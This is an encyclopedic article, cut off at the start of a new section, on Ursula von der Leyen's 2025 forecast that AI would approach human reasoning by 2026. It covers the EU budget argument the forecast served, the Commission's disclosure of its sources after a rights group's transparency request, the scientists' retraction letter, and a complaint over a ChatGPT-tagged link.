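# Ursula von der Leyen's 2025 claim that AI would approach human reasoning within a year

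## The speech and the dispute that followed

On 20 May 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, told a Brussels conference on the European Union (EU) budget that artificial intelligence (AI) would approach human reasoning as early as 2026. She said this had previously been expected around 2050. The claim took up two sentences of her speech.

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a rights group, then used EU transparency law to ask what the forecast was based on. The Commission named Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who all run companies that build AI or the chips for it, and Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montréal. In November 2025 a group of scientists publicly asked von der Leyen to take the claim back, and a Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission was not predicting human-level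 AI for 2026.

### The Commission and its President

The Commission is the EU's executive arm. According to the European Union's *European Commission*, an official overview, it alone drafts proposals for new EU laws, which the European Parliament and the Council (the member states' ministers) then decide on. It also carries out the budget and, together with the EU's Court of Justice, ensures that countries apply EU law. Twenty-seven commissioners, one from each member state, lead it politically. The Commission services work under them. These are permanent departments, each with its own policy area, staffed by lawyers, economists and other specialists. The distinction between politicians and services is relevant to the dispute because the Commission cited its services' professional knowledge when it had to explain the claim.

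National leaders nominate a candidate for Commission President, whom a majority of the European Parliament must approve. The President sets the Commission's policy direction and assigns the commissioners' portfolios, but the commissioners take formal decisions together, usually by consensus. If they vote, the President has one vote like everyone else. A forecast in a President's speech therefore has no legal force, but it is more than a private opinion when the President says "we" at the Commission's own event. The Commission later treated it that way, supplying sources for the claim and explaining through its spokesperson what "we" had meant.

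The Commission also regulates AI. Von der Leyen describes the EU's AI Act as one set of safety rules for 450 million people, replacing what could have been 27 national rulebooks. CERNAI, a research centre, notes that the Act gives the Commission enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models that pose systemic risk. OpenAI and Anthropic sell general-purpose models.

### Why the EU was arguing about its budget

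The EU sets its long-term budget, officially the Multiannual Financial Framework (MFF), for seven years at a time. The budget is mostly a set of ceilings. According to the Council of the EU's *The EU's long-term budget*, it caps both the legal obligations the EU may take on in a year, such as grants and contracts, and the money it may pay out. There are caps for the total and for each broad area of spending, and the annual budgets have to fit within them. The current long-term budget covers 2021 to 2027 and came to €1,216 billion, with a further €807 billion for NextGenerationEU, the EU's pandemic recovery fund.

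Replacing the EU's long-term budget takes years. Every member state has to agree to the spending limits, and the Parliament has to consent, though in practice it can only accept or reject what the governments have settled on. The rules on where the EU's income comes from also need unanimity, and then ratification in every country. The current budget runs out at the end of 2027, so the Commission was preparing its proposal for 2028 to 2034 in the spring of 2025. It presented the first part on 16 July, eight weeks after the speech, and the rest in September. The proposal totalled almost €2 trillion.

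In *Next EU budget must be more flexible, have new revenues*, a Reuters report on the speech, Strupczewski (2025) expected the budget debate to be the toughest and most acrimonious the EU has. It sets countries that pay in more than they get back against those that gain. Farm and regional spending, which together take two thirds of the money, also compete with newer aims such as advanced technology. The pandemic fund made the debate harder still, because the EU had borrowed to give governments €338 billion in grants and the Commission estimated that repayments would take a fifth of the annual budget.

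The Commission's budget department organised the Annual EU Budget Conference on 20 and 21 May 2025, which offered a chance to discuss these issues before the proposal came out. The European Commission's *Annual EU Budget Conference 2025* (2025) lists five questions for debate, none of which mentions AI. They concern growth across Europe's regions, investment and competitiveness, spending abroad, new sources of revenue, and how to get better results from the money.

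Von der Leyen made the claim while arguing for an EU budget that would be more flexible, more coherent and simpler, and for new income to pay for it. The Commission published her text as *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference* (2025). She complained that 90% of the current budget had been allocated in advance, by people planning in 2019 and 2020 for a different world. AI was her first example of what such planning misses. When the EU negotiated that budget, she said, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050." She then said, "Now we expect this to happen already next year." Her next example was natural disasters.

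The published text carries the usual "check against delivery" warning, since speakers depart from their scripts, but Strupczewski quoted the same two sentences that day. The Reuters report used them as von der Leyen had, to illustrate why the budget should be more flexible, and did not assess the forecast.

Eighteen months later, with the "next year" of the speech almost over, the EU still had no agreement on the budget. EU leaders had aimed to reach a deal by the end of 2026, but they failed after more than 12 hours of talks at a summit that broke up early on 27 November 2026, as Hürriyet Daily News' *EU leaders fail to agree on seven-year budget* (2026) reported. The next day, Euronews published *What now for the EU budget after a chaotic, inconclusive summit?* (2026). The leaders were to try again on 17 and 18 December.

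### The order of events

- 11 February 2025: At the AI Action Summit in Paris, von der Leyen told an audience of political and business leaders that "some expect" models that approach human reasoning within a year.
- 20 May 2025: At the budget conference in Brussels she made the claim, this time saying that "we" expect it.
- By about July 2025: ICCL filed an access-to-documents request, under the EU regulation that gives the public a right to documents held by EU institutions (Regulation (EC) No 1049/2001), to find out what the claim rested on.
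- By October 2025: The Commission sent its written reply, the disclosure, with the four names and links to material behind the claim.
- 10 November 2025: Scientists asked von der Leyen, in an open letter that ICCL published, to retract the claim.
- 10 November 2025, the same day: A Commission spokesperson defended the claim as a point about how fast AI was moving.
- 14 November 2025: ICCL made public a complaint to the European Ombudsman about the use of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, in the disclosure.

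Von der Leyen had already mentioned the one-year timeline in February, three months before the budget conference, but she presented it then as other people's expectation. The Commission published the text as *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit* (2025).

The two dates in the middle of the list are approximate. L'Indipendente, an Italian news site, reported in *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* (2025) that ICCL waited about three months for an answer. ICCL's copy of the reply is in an October 2025 folder on its website, so the Commission had answered by the end of that month, and ICCL probably sent its request no later than July.

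The Commission named its sources before any scientist had publicly asked for a retraction. The opening paragraphs of the scientists' letter, which the blogger peberanek (2025) reproduced in *AI a velká očekávání (4)*, refer to a Commission disclosure that "followed a lengthy process to obtain this information," so the signatories already had the names when they wrote. Most of the coverage began with the letter, which could give readers the impression that the protest had forced the disclosure. Combs (2025), in *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence*, for instance, opened with the letter and came to the request only further down. The spokesperson's milder account of the claim came after the letter, nearly six months after the speech, so the disclosure is the earlier evidence of what the two sentences were based on.

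Reports also differ on who wrote the letter. Combs attributed it to ICCL. MLex, a regulatory news service, reported in *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025) that 73 scientists from Europe, the UK and North America wrote it and ICCL published it, which fits the letter's first line ("We, experts in artificial intelligence"). The confusion is understandable because Kris Shrishak, a senior fellow at ICCL, signed the letter, spoke to the press about it and the later complaint, and was the person the Commission had addressed its reply to. By 14 November, more than 200 academics had signed the letter, according to L'Indipendente.

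RTÉ, Ireland's public broadcaster, reported the spokesperson's defence in *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*. "We are saying that progress is moving faster than older forecasts suggested," the spokesperson said, adding that planning should prepare for different scenarios.

The complaint to the Ombudsman is secondary to the dispute over the forecast. The Brussels Times' *European Ombudsman at a crossroads* describes the Ombudsman's job as investigating complaints against the Commission and the other EU institutions. ICCL objected that at least one link in the disclosure had come from ChatGPT and that the Commission had not said so, according to RTÉ's *ICCL files complaint against European Commission over use of ChatGPT*. It did not ask for a ruling on whether AI would approach human reasoning. The Commission answered that its staff use AI in their daily work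 under guidelines and always with human oversight. Even if the Ombudsman agreed with ICCL on every point, that would settle only how the Commission wrote its reply.

### AGI, human-level AI and timeline forecasts

Von der Leyen spoke of AI that would "approach human reasoning". Others soon restated her claim in different words, most of them stronger. MLex summarised it as AI reaching human-level reasoning by the next year, and L'Indipendente likewise translated "approach" with the Italian for "reach". The headline of Combs's article uses "superintelligence", which the article explains as a hypothetical AI that would surpass human reasoning. Von der Leyen used that word in neither speech. The signatories also wrote about "AGI". These terms mean different things, and someone could easily expect one of them in 2026 but not another.

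Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, unlike a program that does one thing, such as playing chess. Some definitions are based on paid work and others on mental abilities. There is no agreed test, so people can disagree about whether the same system is AGI.

"Human-level AI" is a looser term. It means AI that performs as well as a person, but it does not specify which person (an average adult or an expert), which tasks, or how reliably. Chess programs passed the best human players in the 1990s but could not summarise a letter.

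A timeline forecast states when AI will be able to do a particular thing. A careful one defines the ability precisely enough for people to check the forecast later, and gives a probability along with the date, such as an even chance by 2040. Von der Leyen gave two dates but no probability, and her word "approach" left it unclear how close AI had to come to human reasoning.

### Why the case drew attention

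Von der Leyen's forecast stood out among the many bold AI forecasts of 2025 because she leads the European Commission, which enforces the AI Act, and she spoke on its behalf. Her sources turned out to include the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, so the Commission appeared to have taken its view of the technology partly from companies it regulates. The signatories raised this concern too, warning that such statements weaken the ability of Commission staff to judge what AI suppliers tell them. L'Indipendente noted that three of the four people named run companies that gain financially when expectations of AI are high.

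Bengio does not fit that description of a salesman. He is an academic and a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Von der Leyen was not simply a booster of the industry either. Combs recalled that in 2023 she had pressed AI companies to adopt a code of conduct as soon as possible.

The written record of where the claim came from mattered at least as much as who made it. Politicians often repeat forecasts, and the public seldom learns their sources. In this case, ICCL had a legal right to ask, the Commission had to answer in writing, and anyone could then look up what the four people had said. The dispute shifted from whether a politician had exaggerated to specific statements by named people.

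In October 2025, weeks before the letter, hundreds of public figures, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a petition to prohibit the development of superintelligence. The scientists who wrote to von der Leyen, by contrast, regarded talk of very powerful AI as marketing in the middle of a speculative bubble. Shrishak and Birhane (2025), who both signed the letter, argued in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* that the expectations in her speech had already entered the Commission's written plans for AI, and so influenced decisions about public money.

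## What the sentence says and what it does in the budget argument

Von der Leyen claimed that AI would "approach human reasoning" not "around 2050" but "next year". Most of the words in this claim have more than one plausible meaning, so the forecast can be modest or startling depending on how a listener interprets them. Both sides of the later dispute could find support in it.

### The words of the claim

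AI could "approach" human reasoning without ever reaching it. Approaching is also gradual, so anyone who checks the claim at the end of 2026 must first decide how close is close enough. A model that scores 70% on a test where people score 90% might be close to human reasoning or far from it, depending on what it gets wrong.

"Human reasoning" is vaguer still. People reason when they prove a theorem, work out why a car won't start, or guess what a silent colleague is thinking, and an AI could be good at proofs but bad at reading people. Like "human-level AI", the phrase also leaves open which person to compare with and how reliable the AI has to be. Reliability matters because a person who understands a type of problem can usually still solve it when it is reworded, whereas an AI model may solve it once and fail on the reworded version. The phrase does not cover physical skill, however, so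 a robot's inability to fold a shirt is not evidence against the claim.

"Next year" is more precise than "around 2050", which allows a margin of several years on either side. It can only mean 2026, which began about seven months after the speech and ends about nineteen months after it. Von der Leyen gave no probability, but "expect" normally means that the speaker thinks something is more likely than not. She gave no source for either date.

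The first "we", in "we thought", could mean people in general, as in "we used to think stress caused ulcers". It could also mean the governments and EU institutions that negotiated the budget, or the Commission alone. But elsewhere in the speech, von der Leyen used the word mostly for the EU and its executive. She said "we" raised money for the member states and "we" used up the budget's flexibility on floods and an earthquake, and she recalled long meetings with "our services". So a listener had good reason to take the second "we", in "we expect", to mean the Commission.

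### A weak and a strong reading

On the weak reading, von der Leyen meant that AI would come close to people on many reasoning tasks. Results such as a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, would satisfy it. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organisations RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations, lists that score among AI models' achievements by late 2025. It also lists programming at the level of the world's top competitors and better results than doctors on some tests of diagnosis.

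On the strong reading, she meant that AI would come close to people across the whole range of reasoning and be as reliable, which no exam result could establish. The same report describes models that struggled to spot a fourth stripe added to the Adidas logo and answered trick questions wrongly. Anthropic's Claude could sometimes automate hours of work that junior software engineers find hard, but it could not reliably run a small vending-machine business. Researchers call this unevenness a "jagged frontier". To satisfy the strong reading, one system would have to win an olympiad medal, run the vending-machine business for a year with no more blunders than a competent shopkeeper, and do about as well at other jobs it had not seen before.

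A reader can accept the weak reading for 2026 and reject the strong one. Negele and colleagues quote the claim on their first page as a sign of how openly senior policymakers now talk about powerful AI. They define AGI by economically useful cognitive work, and their own plausible window for it is 2030 to 2040, or potentially earlier.

The verb "approach" supports the weak reading of von der Leyen's sentence. The 2050 date supports the strong one, because even in 2020 it would have been a very late guess for AI that was merely good at many reasoning tasks. The word "this" in "we expect this to happen" refers to the event in her previous sentence, so she was claiming that the expected date of a single event had moved by some 24 years. The size of that jump made the sentence striking, but part of it comes from swapping one event for another if the 2050 date came from forecasts of AI that fully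 matches people and the 2026 date from a looser idea of AI that gets close.

### From "some expect" to "we expect"

Von der Leyen sounded less sure in November 2023. At the first international summit on AI safety, held at Bletchley Park in England, she said she did not know how close machines that can reason were: "Some say they will exist in 5 years, some say not" (European Commission, *Remarks of President von der Leyen at the Bletchley Park AI Safety Summit*, 2023). She also called scientists' independence essential and wanted them to have the resources to evaluate AI's risks. Two years later, her critics made a similar request when they urged her to seek impartial scientific evidence.

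At the Paris summit on 11 February 2025, von der Leyen no longer mentioned the people who "say not". She remarked that three new generations of AI models had appeared in little more than a year, then said, "Some expect models that will approach human reasoning within a year's time." On 20 May, she attributed the expectation to "we" instead of "some".

The May version sounded more confident, but it also extended the deadline by more than ten months. A year from the Paris speech ended in February 2026, while "next year", said in May 2025, runs to the end of December 2026.

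The change from "some expect" to "we expect" matters more, because it changes what would make the sentence true. "Some expect" is true if a few people hold the view, even if 2026 passes without any such AI, so a sceptic could have said it. With "we expect", von der Leyen presents the forecast as the Commission's own judgement, which events can prove wrong. A list of names would have been enough to support the Paris version, but readers of this one can ask what the Commission knew that led it to this view.

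"Some" also implies that others disagree, as many did in the spring of 2025. Between the two speeches, Fortune (2025) reported that leaders of big AI companies were predicting human-level or better AI soon, and that many researchers regarded this as marketing spin. The May speech gave no sign of this disagreement.

Von der Leyen did not explain what had changed in those three months, and perhaps nothing had. The Paris speech was entirely about AI, while the May speech was about the budget and gave AI only a few sentences, so a speechwriter may have cut the attribution to save space. Whatever the reason, dropping it turned a report of other people's views into an institutional forecast.

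### The argument about the budget

The claim was there to support a conclusion about public spending. Spelled out, the reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. The EU commits about 90% of its seven-year budget at the start.
2. The money set aside for flexible use came to less than 4%.
3. Nobody can foresee what the EU will face over such a long period. AI and natural disasters are examples.
4. The next budget should therefore be less rigid.

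Both figures appear, in slightly more exact form, in the European Commission's *The road to the next multiannual financial framework* (2025), a policy paper that carries the same date as the Paris speech. The Commission put the committed share at more than 90% of the budget and the pandemic recovery fund together. It put the flexible part at 3.65% of the budget's overall ceilings, which on €1,216 billion is roughly €44 billion over seven years. (The percentages have different bases, so they should not add up to 100.)

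The same paper makes a good case that this was too little. The EU used up the 2021 and 2022 allocations of its two main emergency instruments. By the time governments revised the budget in 2024, it had also assigned three quarters of the unallocated margins meant to last all seven years. The main cause was Russia's war against Ukraine, along with natural disasters. The disasters cost more than €50 billion in each of 2021 and 2022, compared with an average of €16 billion a year over the last decade. The EU often had to redirect money it had already promised for other purposes, sometimes through lengthy procedures.

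None of this depends on AI. The Commission made its case in February without an AI forecast, and it had made much the same case years earlier. In May 2018, when it proposed the budget that von der Leyen was now criticising, it called the existing one "still too rigid" and blamed slow reactions on a lack of flexibility, in a text that EU Monitor reproduces. In July 2025, the Commission's *A dynamic EU Budget for the priorities of the future* (2025) again pointed to improvised responses to crises. The Commission has evidently wanted a more flexible budget for years, whatever it thought about AI.

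AI still adds something to the third step, because it was meant to show that technology can upset a spending plan, as war and floods can. But the old forecast is enough for that purpose. Von der Leyen could have said that in 2020 people expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050, and that hardly anyone would plan on that date now. The lesson would have been the same, that long-range expectations about technology go out of date and budgets should keep some money free. She did need a reason for dropping the old date, but she could have cited OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022, less than two years into the budget period. This was better evidence of unpredictability than an advance she only expected, because it had already happened and the audience could judge how well anyone had foreseen it.

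The new date gives the argument some support, because a planner could reasonably ignore an event around 2050, far outside the current budget period, but 2026 falls within it. If the forecast was right, the EU had planned seven years of spending on the assumption that something important would not happen in that time, when it was about to happen. But the example is incomplete because von der Leyen did not say what the EU would have bought, or not bought, had it known.

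The new date also works against her argument about the budget, which starts in 2028. If AI was going to approach human reasoning in 2026, planners would know about it two years before the budget began and could commit money to it in advance, which is an argument for earmarking. Later in the speech she did ask for AI money, when she proposed a single competitiveness fund for strategic sectors "from artificial intelligence to space", but she did not connect the forecast to that request.

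Immediately after the claim, von der Leyen said it is "simply impossible" to determine today where innovation will lead by the end of the next budgetary cycle. The two statements are consistent, because that cycle ends in 2034 and a person can be fairly sure about next year but quite unsure about nine years from now. AI that came close to human reasoning might even make the years after it harder to foresee, which is probably the best defence of putting the two statements together.

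Her confidence is harder to defend. By her own account, the expected date had moved by about 24 years over a five-year period. A forecaster with that record should give the next date a wide margin. Von der Leyen applied that caution to spending but not to her own forecast. She was more careful about natural disasters a few sentences later, saying that they would become more frequent but that no one could predict where or when the next one would hit. She could have said likewise that AI would keep advancing fast but that nobody knew when it would reach any particular point.

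Even a perfect forecast would not settle how flexible the budget should be. The European Commission acknowledged that the EU budget is mainly for investment and has to balance flexibility against predictability. Farmers, regions and research institutes plan around the money they have been told to expect, and they cannot count on money held back for surprises.

### How retellings hardened the claim

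In November 2025, RTÉ summarized the claim accurately in a few words, reporting that AI was "expected to approach human reasoning" the next year. Many others made the claim stronger, both in press coverage of the letter and elsewhere.

The exaggeration began on the day of the speech, when a user called sanyer posted the passage on LessWrong, an online forum where people follow AI forecasts closely, under the title *President of European Commission expects human-level AI by 2026* (2025). The post quotes von der Leyen correctly, including her sentence about innovation being impossible to foresee, but the title turns the weak reading into something much closer to the strong one, and many people see only the title. sanyer, who was not attacking her, called the claim remarkable for such a senior official and took it as a sign that the range of respectable opinion on AI policy had shifted.

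A critic later made nearly the same change. In *Politicians like experts, AI has visionaries, and that’s a problem*, a column for the Irish technology site TechCentral.ie, Walsh (2025) wrote that von der Leyen had said AI "will reach human-levels of reasoning in 2026", and a few lines later asked "Superintelligent AI? Really?" Walsh also dated the speech, then six months old, to "last week". The column's broader point, that what industry figures tell politicians is partial and serves their own interests, does not depend on these details. But its readers would have thought that von der Leyen had made a bolder forecast than she did and that scientists had objected within days.

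More careful writers also changed the claim. Negele and colleagues kept "approaching" but introduced the quotation with "human-level capabilities", which covers more than reasoning. Shrishak and Birhane wrote that von der Leyen had echoed technology executives' claims about "AGI" and "superintelligence", neither of which she mentioned. The online magazine Meer misquoted the Paris speech, printing "Some experts predict" where she had said "Some expect". But Meer also softened the forecast by writing that models "could" approach human reasoning.

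Enthusiasts and critics thus exaggerated in the same direction, because "Human-level AI by 2026" is a better headline for enthusiasts and an easier target for critics. This made the dispute harder to follow, since showing that AI will not match people in 2026 refutes the headline but not a forecast that AI would come close on many tasks.

One commenter on the LessWrong post objected to its title. The commenter found "approaching human level" reasonable and thought von der Leyen was saying that she had listened to experts and moved towards shorter timelines in general, rather than really trying to make a prediction. This interpretation fits the budget argument, which requires only a general shift, and it is close to the Commission spokesperson's explanation in November. It fits the wording less well, because she didn't need to name a year to say that AI is moving faster than people used to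 think.

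## How the Commission came to name its sources

Von der Leyen had given no source for the claim, so Kris Shrishak of ICCL made an access-to-documents request to find out what it was based on. The rules for such requests help explain the kind of answer he got and why it does not show when the Commission found its sources.

### What people can ask for

Regulation (EC) No 1049/2001 gives the public access to documents that an EU institution has "drawn up or received", as Privacy International explains in *How New EU Access to Documents Rules Can Reduce Transparency*. Any EU citizen, any resident of a member state and any organisation registered in one can request a document without giving a reason. These documents would include a briefing for a speech or a company's email that the Commission had kept.

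The Commission can refuse to release documents to protect things such as defence, privacy, commercial interests or its own decision-making. EU judges have repeatedly told it to interpret these exceptions narrowly and to consider each document separately. But they have let it presume that whole categories of documents, such as the files of ongoing antitrust investigations, are confidential. In December 2024 the Commission put a list of these presumptions into its internal rules and added its proceedings under two laws on digital companies, the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act. Privacy International objects that no court had approved that addition.

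None of this should have been much of an obstacle to a request about the claim. Interviews and research papers are public. The Commission might have tried to withhold drafts of the speech to protect its decision-making, but von der Leyen had already delivered the speech.

The right also covers only existing documents, which is a more serious limitation. Shrishak could ask for the briefing behind the claim, if there was one, but he could not make the Commission write a justification. If a speechwriter had taken the forecast from the news, there might have been no document to hand over. Officials can then reply that they hold no such document, or they can do more than the law requires and explain the claim. An explanation is more useful to the applicant, but officials write it after the event, knowing what the applicant wants to find out.

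### Deadlines and appeals

A request can go through three stages:

1. The applicant writes to the Commission, which registers the request and has 15 working days to reply. In exceptional cases it can give itself 15 more.
2. If the Commission refuses, or misses the deadline, the applicant can send a "confirmatory application", which asks it to reconsider. The Secretariat-General, the Commission's central coordinating department, handles these. The same time limits apply.
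3. If the Commission refuses again, the applicant can complain to the European Ombudsman or sue in the EU's General Court. Silence counts as a refusal, as in a 2025 case that the European Ombudsman took up after the Commission failed to answer a confirmatory application in time.

The Ombudsman costs nothing to use but can only make recommendations. The General Court can annul a refusal.

Yann-Aël Le Borgne's *I would like access to Guidelines for staff*, posted on the public website AsktheEU, is an example of a request that went fairly well. Le Borgne asked for the Commission's internal AI guidelines on 10 November 2025, the day of the scientists' letter. The Commission registered the request that day but would not start work until Le Borgne supplied a postal address. Although it had already described these guidelines in public, it moved its deadline from 1 December to 22 December because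 it had to consult the several departments that held the documents. It sent ten guides in December.

Other applicants wait much longer. One asked in January 2024 for a text message that the French president had sent von der Leyen about a trade deal with the South American bloc Mercosur. According to the European Ombudsman, the Commission made no initial decision, and the applicant sent a confirmatory application in May 2025. In July the Commission answered that it had searched exhaustively but had not found the message. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, told The Brussels Times that 70% of her inquiries into the Commission's handling of access requests concern delays. A Commission spokesperson told the newspaper that the Commission receives "a colossal number of requests" and usually manages to reply quickly.

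When the Commission says it has no documents, it may also have to explain why. In May 2025, the month of the speech, the General Court ruled against it over a New York Times reporter's request for text messages between von der Leyen and the head of the drug company Pfizer. Privacy International reports that the judges held that the Commission could not simply claim it had been unable to find the messages. In its *Statement by the Commission on the decision by the General Court*, the Commission accepted that it owed the reporter "a more detailed explanation" and promised a new decision.

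So when ICCL's request arrived, officials had a recent reason to avoid just replying that they held no documents. That may be partly why they supplied names and links, although they have not said so publicly.

### What the Commission told ICCL

Shrishak waited about three months for the Commission's reply, which came by the end of October 2025. The first stage should take no more than 30 working days, or about six weeks, even with the extension. The Commission may have missed its deadline, the period may have started late, as it did for Le Borgne, or Shrishak may have needed a confirmatory application.

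L'Indipendente published the fullest press account of the disclosure. The Commission said it based the claim on the professional knowledge of its services and an analysis of the scientific literature. It cited the experts Yoshua Bengio, Dario Amodei, Jensen Huang and Sam Altman. It also supplied links, and Combs reports that it provided quotes.

People outside the Commission cannot check "professional knowledge". The phrase could mean that AI specialists in the Commission services had studied the question and reached a view, or that an official followed the news. If specialists had written down their view before the speech, their note would have been the kind of document an applicant can demand, but L'Indipendente does not mention one.

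The reference to scientific literature is easier to test, but the list of names fits it poorly. Scientific literature normally means papers that set out their methods and data so that other researchers can look for mistakes. The three executives mostly publish their forecasts in interviews, speeches and blog posts, so the word "scientific" depends heavily on Bengio. (The scientists' letter names the three executives and leaves him out.)

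The reported sources also concern only the claim's new date. Neither L'Indipendente nor Combs mentions a source for the 2050 date, which needed one just as much.

### The link from ChatGPT

At least one of the links contained the tag `utm_source=chatgpt.com`. Website owners use tags like this to record where their visitors come from, such as a newsletter or an advertisement. The tag sits at the end of a web address and normally doesn't change which page opens. When ChatGPT searches the web and cites a page, it can add a tag with its own name to the link. Anyone who copies the link into a letter also copies the tag unless they delete it.

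The tag is therefore good evidence that the link came from ChatGPT. The obvious explanation is that an official asked ChatGPT a question and pasted a link from the answer. The official could also have copied the link from a colleague's email without opening ChatGPT.

According to RTÉ, ICCL complained that ChatGPT had "generated" the link. A tag of this kind points to a web search, which usually finds pages that exist, though the word "generated" could suggest that the chatbot made the address up, as chatbots sometimes do when they answer from memory.

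The tag is not evidence that ChatGPT wrote the reply, since an official could have written every word and used ChatGPT only to find an interview. It also doesn't show who chose the four names, which matters more. If the official already had Altman in mind and needed a link to something he had said, they used ChatGPT only for a small clerical task. But if the official asked ChatGPT who expects AI to approach human reasoning by 2026 and copied the names it gave, the Commission told ICCL that the claim rested on people whom a chatbot had suggested afterwards, without any access to what von der Leyen's staff had read.

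The official's question to ChatGPT would settle this, but the Commission has not made it public. The other links are little help, because a link without a tag might have come from somewhere other than ChatGPT, or someone might have removed the tag.

### Before the speech or after the request?

The four people's statements could be the basis of the claim only if someone who worked on the speech knew of those statements before 20 May 2025. An official could instead have collected them in the summer or autumn because ICCL had asked.

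There is some evidence that the idea, at least, came before the budget conference. Von der Leyen had told the Paris summit in February that "some expect" models to approach human reasoning within a year, so her staff knew of such forecasts three months earlier. The heads of AI companies were making them in public at the time, and it is quite plausible that the claim came from Altman, Amodei and others like them, even if nobody had written a list of names.

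The links seem more likely to have been added after the speech. If a briefing for the speech had contained them, an official could have released the briefing, since the regulation exists to give access to documents. The reported reply reads more like an answer to the question "who says so?". The ChatGPT tag fits this too, since it suggests that someone had to look for at least one source. But this is weak evidence, because ChatGPT could already search the web before the speech, and an official could have pasted the same link, tag included, into a briefing in May.

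Most likely, the speechwriters relied on a general impression of what AI leaders were predicting, and an official later found statements to match. This need not have been dishonest, since people often remember a forecast better than where they read it. But if so, the disclosure records which sources the Commission was prepared to cite in the autumn of 2025, not a judgement it had made in May. The phrase "analysis of the scientific literature" would also overstate what happened before the speech.

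The dates of the linked pages are the easiest check. A page published after 20 May 2025 cannot have been a source for the speech, but an earlier date shows only that the page could have been one. Better evidence would be annotated drafts of the speech, material the Commission services sent to the President's office, or emails about the AI passage.

The Commission does release papers of this kind. According to the European Ombudsman, in August 2025 it gave a journalist the minutes of a meeting and five annexes to the briefing for it. In another case, the Commission could not reasonably explain why it had found no internal exchanges from before a meeting, and the Ombudsman ruled its handling of the request maladministration. Anyone who asked for the drafts and briefings behind the budget speech would therefore have some grounds to insist on a proper search.

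Even a proper search might not find much. The Commission says it registers "important" documents, and an official might not have considered a note about two sentences important. Under its 2024 rules, staff should also follow security advice on making messages on work phones disappear automatically. If von der Leyen's team settled the wording by text message, those messages may no longer exist.

### The staff guidelines and the complaint

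In its November 2025 complaint to the Ombudsman, ICCL accused the Commission of breaking its own AI guidelines. According to L'Indipendente, it also argued that EU institutions have a duty to give accurate information and that developers design chatbots to be convincing, not necessarily reliable. Officials who rely on chatbots may fail to respect people's right to good administration. Shrishak told RTÉ that public bodies should always disclose when they have used generative AI in a public document and give details of the tool, even if staff have checked its output.

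The Commission's information management board adopted the guidelines on 27 April 2023, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission issues internal guidelines on using generative AI models*. The text, the European Commission's *Guidelines for Staff on the Use of Online Available Generative Artificial Intelligence*, covers public tools such as ChatGPT and applies to contractors as well as officials. It doesn't ban them. It even mentions writing briefings and summarising public consultations as things they could help with. But it sets five rules:

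- Staff must never give the tool personal data or information that is not already public.
- They should check its answers for bias and factual errors.
- They should check that its output does not infringe copyright.
- They must "never directly replicate" its output in public documents.
- They should never rely on it for critical and urgent work.

ICCL's accusation depends on the ban on copying. The official does seem to have copied a piece of ChatGPT's output exactly, including the tag. But the rule gives "the creation of Commission texts" as its example, which suggests that it was meant to cover prose, and a link is only the address of a page that somebody else wrote. The Commission could also argue that a letter to one applicant is not a public document, although it must have known that ICCL was likely to publish it.

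It is doubtful that pasting one link broke that rule. The accusation would be much stronger if ChatGPT had also supplied the names or the wording.

The duty to check answers may matter more to readers who want to know whether the claim had a sound basis. The official who added the link followed the guidelines only if they read the page and confirmed that it supported the claim. The leftover tag suggests haste, but it doesn't show that the official skipped this check, because careful readers also leave tags in links.

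None of the five rules requires staff to disclose that they have used AI. If the 2023 text still applied when the Commission wrote its reply, Shrishak was in effect asking for a better rule on disclosure. But that text may no longer have applied. The Commission told RTÉ that it had updated its guidelines in May 2025, while Le Borgne's request refers to a July 2025 revision. Both dates fall before the reply became public.

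The Commission's public response did not address the link. "We have our own GPT tool," a spokesperson told RTÉ. The tool, GPT@EC, is not the public ChatGPT, but it reaches OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud service, according to a data-protection notice from the European Ombudsman. Shrishak and Birhane put its estimated cost at about €7 million over three years.

The tag in the disclosure names the public ChatGPT website, so the existence of an internal tool does not explain it. If anything, having an internal tool makes it less clear why someone used the public one. The 2023 guidelines set rules for public tools and provide for a case-by-case assessment of the Commission's own.

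No decision on ICCL's complaint had become public by early December 2026, more than a year after ICCL announced it. The Ombudsman's inquiries into access to documents took an average of 104 working days in 2025, or about five months, so an ordinary inquiry would probably have finished by then. The Ombudsman may not have opened an inquiry. Complainants must first try to resolve the matter with the institution, and if ICCL had not raised the ChatGPT link with the Commission beforehand, she could have rejected the complaint for that reason. Her office was also busy, registering around 3,500 complaints in 2025, 54% more than the year before, partly because AI tools had told people that the office existed.

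The European Ombudsman has looked at the Commission's use of AI in other cases. In March 2024, her office began collecting information on how the Commission decides to use AI, according to the Commission's reply. The Ombudsman's *Closing Note on the Strategic Initiative* welcomed that the Commission had published an account of its approach without being asked.

On 30 October 2026 Anjinho went further in a case about outside experts who assess applications for EU funding. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission to improve recording of AI use in evaluation* (2026) calls for more accountability and transparency when these experts use AI. The request does not cover letters like the one to ICCL, but a similar record of what the official asked ChatGPT and when could have shown whether the Commission was looking for a source before the speech or for an answer to Shrishak.

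## What the four people it named had said

L'Indipendente and Combs reported whom the Commission had cited, but not which pages it had linked. The statements below are the main public forecasts that each of the four had made before the speech on 20 May 2025, so they probably include the ones the Commission cited. Later forecasts are left out because they could not have informed the speech. In "The Gentle Singularity", for instance, Altman predicted that 2026 would likely bring AI systems that can come up with new insights. An official looking for support in the summer of 2025 could easily have found that essay, but Altman published it on 10 June, three weeks after the speech.

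### Amodei and the year 2026

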